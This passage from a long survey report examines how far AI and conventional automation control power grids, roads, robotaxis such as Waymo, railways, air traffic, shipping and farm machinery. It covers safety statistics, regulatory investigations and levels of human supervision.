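Real transmission networks have thousands of buses, and simulating them takes longer. Krame Kadurha and colleagues estimate that the computing time for each proposal grows with the number of buses to the power of 1.5. A grid of 5,000 buses is about 42 times the size of theirs, so each simulation would take about 280 times as long. A decision that took 0.77 seconds would then take about three and a half minutes, and a larger grid would probably also need more proposals. On this rough estimate, size looks like a manageable problem, because many processors can simulate different proposals at once.

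Faster software would help too. The open-source program PowSyBl analyses grids but does not control them. RTE and TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, already use it, and TenneT made its calculations ten times faster with it, according to Tech.eu's *Google.org grants $2.5M to LF Energy to modernise Europe's electricity grids* (2026).

The lack of fast dynamics is harder to fix. At each step the simulator calculates only the steady state that the grid settles into, and skips the seconds in between, when governors respond and voltages swing. A switching action that looks safe five minutes later in the simulator could cause a swing on a real grid that trips a generator within seconds. Han and colleagues treat switching between steady states, switching during a disturbance, and moving from one layout to another as three separate problems. A high L2RPN score is evidence about only the first.

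The controller also needs accurate information about the state of the grid. On a real grid, some measurements arrive late, conflict or go missing, and a separate program has to estimate the true state from the rest. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say deployment requires such a program, but they did not test what happens when its estimate is wrong. Simulating every action the controller proposes would then give little protection, because the simulation would start from the same wrong estimate.

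In the challenge, one program controls all three regions, whereas real operators have to coordinate with colleagues and with neighbouring grids. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a newer benchmark that researchers developed with transmission operators, divides control among several programs, so it tests coordination between programs but not between people.

Grid companies are taking part in some of this research. The German energy company E.ON worked with researchers to study how uncertainty affects a learned controller for low-voltage local grids, according to RWTH Aachen's *Paper on AI in low-voltage grids accepted at SEST 2026* (2026). The announcement does not describe a trial on a live network.

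A project at TenneT is closer to daily operation. Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) describes a tool the company was developing to plan switching for TenneT's operators a day ahead. This would be assisted operation, and it avoids several of the simulator's weaknesses. Engineers have hours to run a plan through detailed simulations of voltage and frequency, check it against the N-1 rule and discuss it with neighbouring operators before carrying it out.

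## How far has driving been handed to machines, and who manages the roads?

AI is allowed to do far more on the road than in a grid control room. In several American and Chinese cities, machine-learning software drives paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. But road networks still depend mostly on conventional automation and the engineers who look after it.

### How a driverless car works

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Software matches the readings against a detailed stored map to work out exactly where the car is. Neural networks identify nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and estimate how each is moving.

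The software then predicts several paths that each road user might take over the next few seconds and assigns a probability to each path. A planner compares possible paths for the car itself, looking for one that makes progress, obeys traffic law and leaves enough room even if a less likely prediction comes true. This cycle repeats several times a second.

Much of the planner's job is choosing a speed that leaves room to stop:

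stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

With a reaction time of half a second and hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and 14.5 metres from 25 mph. Driving software therefore has to slow the car where a parked van could hide a child. In January 2026 a Waymo car doing about 17 mph struck a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a Waymo statement that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, which assumes the human driver would have approached at the same speed. Federal investigators are also examining how the cars should behave around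 schools at drop-off time, including how fast they should drive.

The last steps are the fallback stop that Level 4 requires and a request for remote assistance when the software is only uncertain how to proceed. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

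Maps, weather, road type and permits all limit where and when driverless cars can operate. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began a gradual return at the end of July. The five areas in its safety data get little snow, so the data provide almost no evidence about winter driving in Denver, one of the cities where it opened service in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Unusual events can also disrupt the cars on roads they use regularly. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many of the cars stopped moving.

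### How much driving they do

Waymo operated in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026 and was preparing to open in London and Tokyo, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The company is vague about its fleet size, but Bloomberg's estimates, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest areas, a third of them around San Francisco. In one week of October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

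In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was a state record and 50% more than a year earlier, although the total for the quarter was 3% lower than in the previous one. The cars drove 33.3 million miles that quarter, 47.9% of them without a rider, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new territory, but the data aren't enough to tell.

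By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is a lot for a taxi company but very little compared with all driving in the US. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so they cover Waymo's lifetime total roughly every 45 minutes. Even in California, where people drive roughly 80 billion miles a quarter, Waymo accounts for only about 0.04% of miles driven.

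Chinese companies have reached a similar scale. Baidu's Apollo Go reported a peak of more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026. WeRide also runs driverless cars in Abu Dhabi.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and gave its first public rides without one in January 2026. At that point its ride service in the San Francisco area still used human drivers. The software Tesla sells to car owners in the US is a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise.

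Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage on public roads. Aurora began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the cab, then put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. The observer wasn't there to drive, and by October 2025 Aurora had counted more than 100,000 driverless miles. Kodiak has run trucks with nobody aboard on private roads in the Texas oilfields, and Australian mines have used driverless haul trucks since 2008. Driving is much easier to automate in mines because the owner controls who else is on the road.

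### The crash record

The best outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, preprint) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. It left out freeways, which Waymo didn't use at the time.

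The hard part was counting crashes consistently, because companies had to report almost any contact to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers often report nothing even after a real collision. So the three researchers read every incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash count. Only 159 of 736 crashes across all companies remained, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

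| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate as a share of human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes the police would hear of | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was therefore 68% lower, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Results for single cities are less certain. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

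In its own comparison over all 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number that could partly reflect luck, but even nine such crashes would be a reduction of about 85%.

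The injury crash rate that Waymo assumes for human drivers is two and a half times the one that Teoh and colleagues used, and five times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's figure is higher because it includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Waymo's rate for its own cars is also higher, because it counts minor injuries that the IIHS researchers would have left out. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is almost the same in both analyses, which is reassuring, but the number of crashes that Waymo claims to have prevented depends heavily on these choices.

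Insurance claims can be used to check Waymo's safety without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

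Another complaint is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have also fallen by 82%. A stricter test counts only miles driven with passengers. If 47.9% of miles are empty, Waymo's injury rate rises from 0.67 per million total miles to about 1.3 per million passenger-carrying miles. That is still about two-thirds below the human figure, and human taxis drive empty miles as well.

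Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer. The human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so beating it is a modest standard for a machine that is never drunk. Waymo said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it wanted a benchmark based on a nominally safe driver. It now says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The human average is still the right comparison for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced today's traffic.

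Quartz (2026) also reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Both studies compare the cars with people driving in the same areas, so this doesn't undermine the results there, but the results can't be applied to rural roads or snow. Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough for it to test their effect on deaths alone.

None of this applies to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that all US operators report, but not how often they crash, because most don't publish their mileage. Crash rates can differ widely between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed much more often in San Francisco than human Uber drivers did, while Waymo's crashed less often. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment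 of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

### The school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo cars were driving past these buses. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a formal recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December.

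The violations continued after the recall, with the Austin school district's count rising from 19 to at least 23 by late January. Blad reports nine more in Atlanta. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Its safety chief pointed out that none of these incidents had involved a collision, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The comparison would be more informative if it included how many school buses each group had encountered.

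The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't issue binding orders, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the board's preliminary findings on one Austin case. The Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, the first vehicle to do so, and sent a question to remote assistance: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered no, so the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

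In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate, and it isn't a finding that the cars are defective. Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so later updates may have worked. The safety board expected its own inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

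A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break one important rule. Crash statistics would not have revealed this problem, because nobody was hit. The school district found it with cameras on its buses.

### Who sets the traffic lights

Managing a road network means deciding which streams of traffic go first, which roads to close and where to divert their traffic. Most of this happens through traffic signals. Many signals still follow fixed plans that engineers calculated for the morning, midday and evening, and the plans go out of date as traffic changes.

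Adaptive traffic signals date from the 1970s, when British government researchers developed SCOOT and engineers in Sydney developed SCATS. SCOOT counts vehicles with detectors in the road and predicts when they will reach the junction. A few seconds before each change of lights, it can move the change up to four seconds earlier or later. It also adjusts the timing between neighbouring junctions, so that a group of cars released by one light meets a green at the next, and every few minutes it can lengthen or shorten the whole cycle. SCOOT makes these changes across the network without human approval, following rules written entirely by engineers.

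In the original British trials, run by the laboratory that helped to build the system, SCOOT cut delay by about 12% on average compared with good, up-to-date fixed plans. When university researchers evaluated SCOOT independently in Anaheim, California, in the 1990s, its effect on travel times ranged from a 10% reduction to a 15% increase. The city's detectors were not where SCOOT needed them, which probably explains some of this, but cities often have detectors in the wrong places.

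Reported gains are bigger for newer systems. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, treats each junction as a scheduling problem and sends the planned departures to the next one. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. Surtrac's developers measured these results themselves, comparing it with the existing fixed plans, which are easier to beat than another adaptive system. Surtrac originally used optimisation rather than machine learning.

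Most of the evidence on learned traffic-signal control still comes from simulation. A typical controller trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for shorter queues. It has the same weakness as the learned grid controllers, because a simulator may leave out the badly parked lorry or broken detector that causes trouble on a real street. The British company VivaCity put such a controller in charge of live junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020. In the German town of Lemgo, Fraunhofer researchers used simulation to predict that learned signals would improve traffic flow by 10% to 15%. A separate safety device in the roadside cabinet prevents conflicting green lights, whatever chooses the timings, so experiments are much less dangerous here than on a transmission grid.

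City-wide platforms combine traffic signals with cameras and phone data. Alibaba's City Brain began in Hangzhou in 2016 and took over the timing of many of the city's traffic lights. The company reported that traffic in an early trial district moved up to 15% faster, but no independent evaluation separates the system's effect from that of new roads, new metro lines and driving restrictions. Google's Green Light uses Google Maps data to suggest better timings. City engineers decide whether to use them, so this is assisted operation. In early figures, Google estimated that Green Light could reduce stops by up to 30%.

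Dispatch software for taxi fleets is closer to unattended AI. It decides which car collects which passenger and where idle cars should wait, and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi has used reinforcement learning for this in live service. But the software manages only one company's fleet, and a company such as Waymo has no duty to clear the road for its competitors. Sending empty cars towards expected customers may shorten those customers' waits but add traffic for everyone else.

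### From good drivers to a managed network

Even if every car could drive itself, AI would not necessarily be managing road transport, as a standard example from traffic economics shows. Suppose 1,000 cars travel between two towns. The long road always takes 20 minutes. The time on the short road is proportional to the number of cars using it, from 10 minutes with half of them to 20 minutes with all of them. Each car, choosing for itself, takes the short road because it is never slower, so all 1,000 spend 20 minutes on the trip. If a coordinator sent half of them by the long road, the average would fall to 15 minutes.

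Even if every car drove perfectly, recovering those five minutes would take a controller that can see the whole network and has the authority to send 500 people on a slower route for the benefit of the other 500. Self-driving cars would make such instructions easier to carry out, because software follows a route more reliably than people do. Somebody would still have to decide who takes the slower route, and cities haven't given any AI system that power. Most vehicles will also have human drivers for years, and those drivers can ignore the instructions.

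On the three-step scale, Waymo's driving counts as unattended operation and its service as a whole as supervised autonomous operation, the same as the imaginary fleet of 500 taxis. Baidu's driverless cars belong in roughly the same place, though there is less public evidence about their safety. Tesla was moving from supervised towards unattended operation in Austin in early 2026, but the cars it sells are still supervised.

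Road management is less automated. In cities with adaptive signals, signal timing runs autonomously under supervision in ordinary traffic, mostly through conventional automation. AI mainly assists, although in a few places learned controllers or city platforms change the lights directly. When a bridge closes or a crash blocks a motorway, control room staff decide how to manage the traffic and do much of the work by phoning the police, road crews and bus companies.

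## Can AI control railways, air traffic and shipping?

AI makes few of the decisions in running railways, air traffic or shipping. Driverless metros use conventional automation, and people still settle conflicts between trains or aircraft, with help from software. Railways and airspace do look better suited than roads to central control by AI, because railway controllers know where each train is meant to go and air traffic controllers can order an aircraft to turn, while nobody can tell every driver in a city which road to take.

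### Driverless metros

A driverless metro uses separate computer systems for safety and driving. On most newer lines, each train measures its position from track markers and wheel rotation, and reports it by radio to computers beside the line. Those computers send back the furthest point the train may reach, a safe distance behind the train in front. A protection computer on board continuously checks that the train can stop before that point. At 60 km/h, a train that can reliably brake at 1 metre per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop, plus an allowance for reaction time and errors in the measured position. If the remaining distance falls to that total, the protection computer applies the emergency brake.

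A second program, automatic train operation, drives the train. It controls acceleration, coasting and braking so that the train keeps to its timetable and stops with its doors opposite the platform doors. It can't override the protection computer, so a fault in the driving program will usually make a train late rather than cause a collision. Platform doors keep people off the track, so the train doesn't need to recognise them. Some lines instead use sensors that stop the trains if something falls from the platform.

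At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one such line, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). These lines totalled 2,279 km and made up 14% of the world's 831 metro lines and 11% of its metro track. Their total length had grown by 75% since 2020, mostly in Asia. RATP Dev, a company that operates metros, forecasts that it could double by 2030, according to Railway PRO's *Study*. In its earlier *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), UITP counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and expected that figure to triple by 2023 if projects kept to plan, but it only a little more than doubled.

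Converting an old line is slow because it needs new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and protection at the platform edge. UITP has estimated that the investment can pay for itself within a decade if the work is done when the old equipment is due for replacement, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. A city that has just bought trains that need drivers may therefore wait decades to convert, even if the software improves.

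### Main lines

Main-line trains share their tracks with freight, and much of the track is unfenced. Roads cross it and animals wander onto it. Since 2023, European railways have had a common specification for trains that drive themselves while a driver supervises (grade 2), but driverless operation is still at the demonstration stage.

*The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on about 20 km of regional line in Czechia with several unprotected level crossings. A converted railcar uses cameras, lidar and infrared sensors to look for road vehicles, livestock and other obstacles, and the driving program brakes if they detect one. The railcar finds its position by combining satellite signals with motion sensor data, and a remote driver can take over. The standard European train protection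 system still limits speed and distance, so the new equipment can stop the train early but can't send it past the point the signalling allows.

The specification for driverless trains has gaps, so Gurnik and colleagues had to devise interim solutions for positioning and obstacle detection. They planned track tests for early 2026, and their paper describes what the tests should check but gives no results.

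A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 km to stop, and no sensor on board can detect an obstacle that far away round a bend. Human drivers can't see that far round a bend either, and often hit the obstacle. Regulators will have to decide whether an automated system must outperform human drivers or only match them. Drivers also have duties besides driving, such as inspecting damage and looking after passengers on a train stranded far from a station.

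Some long-distance trains run without drivers. The mining company Rio Tinto has operated driverless iron-ore trains across the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2019, with controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away. But Rio Tinto owns the railway, the trains carry no passengers, and the tracks cross few roads.

### Which train goes first

The network-level task on a railway is deciding the order of trains after a delay, which somebody would have to do even if all trains drove themselves. Suppose a stretch of single track takes ten minutes to cross. Train A is due to enter from the west at 9:00 and train B from the east at 9:10, but A is running 12 minutes late.

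If the dispatcher keeps the planned order, A enters at 9:12 and B has to wait until 9:22, so both trains are 12 minutes late. If B goes first, it runs on time, but A can't enter until 9:20 and is 20 minutes late. Sending B first cuts the total delay from 24 minutes to 20. But if A carries 400 passengers and B carries 100, sending B first raises the passengers' combined delay from 6,000 minutes to 8,000. The better choice depends on what the operator wants to minimise, and on which other trains A and B will hold up later. Twenty choices like this give more than a million combinations.

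Railway signalling prevents collisions whatever the dispatcher decides, but it doesn't always prevent deadlocks, in which trains block each other and none can move without reversing. At many signalling centres, conventional software sets routes automatically from the timetable and uses rules to resolve simple conflicts between trains, while signallers deal with serious disruption.

Researchers test AI for railway control in Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents a railway as a grid of cells, each with room for one train. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single-track version of Flatland and defines safety as no train ever becoming deadlocked.

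Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, a team that includes staff of the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), trained two neural networks for Flatland (*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, 2026). One decides when each train may set off, and the other decides at each junction whether a train should keep to its planned route, take another or stop. Both learned by imitating a slower search program. The researchers trained them only on the program's decisions for trains that reached their destinations.

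The researchers ran 50 simulations at each of five traffic levels, from 7 trains to 80, with random breakdowns. In the 80-train test, on average no more than four trains ended in deadlock, but only about half arrived, which would fail passengers on a real railway. Many of the others never left, because the controller held them back until they had too little time to finish the journey. The researchers deliberately made the test very crowded, with about 64 trains active at once on a map of 35 by 30 cells, and their controller got more trains through than the alternatives they tried.

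A conventional planner that won the 2020 Flatland competition got the most trains to their destinations on the two easiest levels. It did worse on the crowded levels, partly because Castagna and colleagues ran every train at the same speed, while its developers had designed it for mixed speeds. The researchers also treated reaching the destination as more important than arriving on time, and assumed perfect communication and no shortage of trains or staff. Dispatchers regularly deal with such shortages, since a train can't leave if its driver is stuck on another one.

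There is little evidence from working railways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) mentions SBB's Rail Control System, which monitors traffic and offers routing options, and an automatic dispatching assistant at Deutsche Bahn, the German railway. It gives no figures for how much either reduces delays. Castagna and colleagues write that most dispatching still relies on human expertise, and that even a small disruption can spread widely in a system with over 10,000 journeys a day.

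### What an air traffic controller does

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors. The controller of a sector tells pilots which heading to fly and when to climb or descend, and agrees with the controllers of neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary. Away from airports, aircraft under radar control usually have to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners flying straight towards each other, each at 480 knots, would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds.

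Controllers have little time to correct a mistake, so they learn to give instructions that will stay safe even if they never give another. If one aircraft needs to climb through the path of a second, the controller may clear it only to 1,000 feet below the second until they have passed. The two stay apart even if the wind changes, the pilot reacts late or the radio fails. A program that only predicts the most likely flight paths could approve a direct climb that would usually work but would leave no margin for error.

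Air traffic controllers still give most instructions by voice, on a channel that many pilots share. An automated controller would have to understand poor audio, notice when a pilot repeats the wrong altitude, and fit its own calls between everyone else's. Speech recognition has improved so much that this may soon be one of the easier parts of the job. Emergencies are harder. A pilot who loses cabin pressure has to descend quickly, possibly through other traffic, and the controller must clear a path while helping to find a runway. Aircraft can circle to gain time only while their fuel lasts.

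Airliners carry collision-avoidance computers as a last resort. If two airliners get too close, the computers tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the crews follow those instructions even if the controller disagrees. This is conventional automation that works over less than a minute and doesn't organise the traffic.

On the ground, software predicts flight paths and flags possible conflicts. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no operational system makes the controller's decisions, despite more than fifty years of research. They consider ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, the closest to doing so. It relies on heuristics rather than recent AI.

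### Project Bluebird

Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which controls en route traffic over the UK. They argue that academic tests usually simplify the job so much that it no longer resembles air traffic control. So they tested their programs on exercises from the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainees.

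The exercises take place in a fictional sector called Medway. A program can practise on about 30 of them, then sits three unseen 30-minute exams while instructors watch and write reports. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), the project's account of the simulator, reports that it runs a single sector at about 50 times real time, so a program could practise a 30-minute exercise in 36 seconds. The paper also describes how qualified controllers can step into a run or replay it.

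The project has tested two programs, and neither learned its behaviour from data. Hawk follows rules that the team drew from interviews with experts. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft, then repeatedly varies the plans and keeps the better ones. The assessor's verdicts were:

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
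| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Candidates must pass every part of the exam, so neither program passed. The aircraft always stayed far enough apart, but the assessor marked Hawk down for one unsafe instruction and six cases where it failed to ensure separation. Counting only losses of separation would have given both programs full marks for safety.

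Hawk improved quickly once its developers had the instructors' comments. In the first round, some of its aircraft missed the heights agreed with the next sector, and its plans looked short-term. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it spotted conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. Seven months later, the instructors no longer had those complaints.

The marking seems reasonably fair. Human trainees performed some of the 19 runs and programs performed the others, and at least seven instructors independently scored each run. The instructors' rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and were about as consistent for the programs as for the people.

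Even a full pass would have covered only part of the first stage of a controller's training. The team left out radio communication and human factors, fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and could switch off the wind. However, these results are from 2025 and come from systems that used hand-written rules and optimisation, so they are weak evidence about what a learned controller could do with the same training.

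### Official plans for air traffic

Europe's plan for modernising air traffic management defines levels of automation by what is left for the controller to do. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the public-private partnership that coordinates the work, describes them as follows:

- Level 1: software sets out the feasible options, and the controller makes every decision.
- Level 2: software proposes the best solution, and the controller can improve it and has the final say.
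- Level 3: the controller chooses which aircraft or tasks the software handles, and can override it.
- Level 4: software runs everything within a defined scope under human supervision, and proposes a return to a lower level if it may be about to leave that scope.

Levels 1 and 2 are assisted operation, and levels 3 and 4 are supervised autonomous operation. SESAR JU expects European air traffic management to be at level 0 in 2030, with some machine learning in support tools, and at level 2 in 2035. It expects level 4, which is still supervised, by 2045, and only for certain phases of flight. It thinks simple tasks could reach high levels without AI, but complex ones will probably need it.

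The United States is using AI mainly for planning. In 2025 Congress provided $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control, and much of it is being spent on basic equipment such as radios and cables. CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers* reports that in April 2026 Sean Duffy answered "hell no" to the idea of AI managing the airspace instead of controllers. He wanted software that would prevent delays by shifting flight times by a few minutes, up to 45 days in advance. This could cost another $6 billion to $10 billion.

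In June the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a contract for software with two parts, SMART and FMDS. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART will look for clashes between airline schedules, weather and airport capacity before aircraft depart, and managers at the national command centre will use FMDS to adjust schedules and routes. The FAA planned to begin using SMART in autumn 2026. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes one participant as saying that the project wasn't focused on "safety critical functions". This network-level work could save passengers a lot of time, but keeping aircraft apart in flight remains the controllers' job. In May, the FAA (2026) had announced a plan to hire more controllers.

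### Ships

A ship has more time than an aircraft to avoid a collision, but a wider range of jobs to automate. Its navigation system has to combine radar, cameras and the position signals that other ships broadcast, though small boats often broadcast none. It then has to apply collision rules that leave room for a mariner's judgement. Crews also repair engines, fight fires, tie up in port and rescue people from the water.

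The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, still describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though successful trials are becoming more common. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits the Chinese vessel *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. In Norway, the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* entered commercial service on a short coastal route in 2022. It had a crew, which the owner planned to withdraw in stages.

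The IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, after nearly a decade of discussions and trials. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code covers cargo ships and requires them to be as safe as conventional ones. Countries have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Its timetable has the mandatory rules being drafted in 2028, although The Maritime Executive gives that year as the earliest date for binding rules.

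An autonomous ship may still carry a crew under the code, according to an advanced draft described in the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The code also permits ships with nobody aboard, but a human master must remain responsible for the ship at all times, if necessary from an office on land. gCaptain, a shipping news site, considers the timetable fast for an industry whose rules usually take decades to change.

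### Where each mode stands

The table places all software on the three-step scale, whether or not it uses AI, with separate entries for vehicles and networks.

| Mode | Vehicles | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Metros | Unattended on grade 4 lines, except in some emergencies | Supervised autonomous in normal service |
| Main-line railways | Driven by people, or supervised autonomous at grade 2; unattended on a few private freight lines | Supervised autonomous for routine route setting; assisted at most after a disruption |
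| Air traffic | Supervised autonomous, since pilots monitor an autopilot for most of a flight | Assisted |
| Shipping | Mostly supervised autonomous on autopilot at sea, with trials of unattended ships | Little central control outside busy ports and straits |

If the table included only AI systems, the network column would contain nothing above assisted operation. The vehicle column would contain only trials, such as the Czech railcar and some of the autonomous ships.

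Metros are far ahead in automation because their tracks are closed and their trains can respond safely to most faults by stopping. One exception is a train on fire, which should normally try to reach the next station rather than stop in a tunnel. Main-line trains can also stop, but their surroundings are open. Controlled airspace is in some ways more closed than a railway, since nearly every aircraft in it has identified itself and filed a plan, yet air traffic control is the least automated of the network tasks. The fact that aircraft can't stop in flight seems to matter more than how orderly the airspace is. Ships fall between trains and aircraft. They can usually slow down in open water, but a ship that loses power near land can do great damage. In 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people.

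Approval also takes longer when a failure could kill hundreds of people or when many countries must agree on the rules. Better AI could speed up the development of a controller without speeding up its approval much. Approval of Bluebird's programs has barely started, and Carvell and colleagues still have to discuss with the UK regulator what formal assurance of an AI controller would involve.

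## Could food be grown, processed and delivered without people in charge?

Machines already do some farm work with nobody aboard, and algorithms have run greenhouses for more than two months at a time. People still decide what to grow, and usually when to plant and harvest it. They also do most of the work of handling soft or irregular things.

Farmers, processors and shops each make their own decisions, such as how much wheat to plant or which bakery to supply with flour, in response to prices and contracts. No central operator coordinates them, so to run food production, AI would have to run a very large number of businesses.

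### One field through a season

Corn and soybeans on large American farms are among the easiest crops to automate because the fields are big and fairly flat, and the harvest is dry grain that can withstand rough handling by machines.

Soil preparation is the step closest to running on its own. Michael Porter of the machinery maker John Deere describes the process in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025). The farmer takes the tractor to a field he has already mapped, chooses how to till it, adjusts the tool and leaves. If cameras around the tractor detect an obstacle, the tractor stops and alerts the farmer, who checks the pictures on a phone. Somebody still has to refuel the tractor and take it to the next field. John Deere (2026) has since made autonomous tillage available with more tools, including a 69-foot-wide cultivator.

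A driver usually still sits in the cab during planting, although satellite guidance steers the tractor. The planter spaces the seeds automatically and can place fertiliser at each one, but John Deere (2026) describes its newest models as machines for an operator. Farmers often climb down to dig up a few seeds and check their depth, because planting too shallow all day can ruin a large part of the crop.

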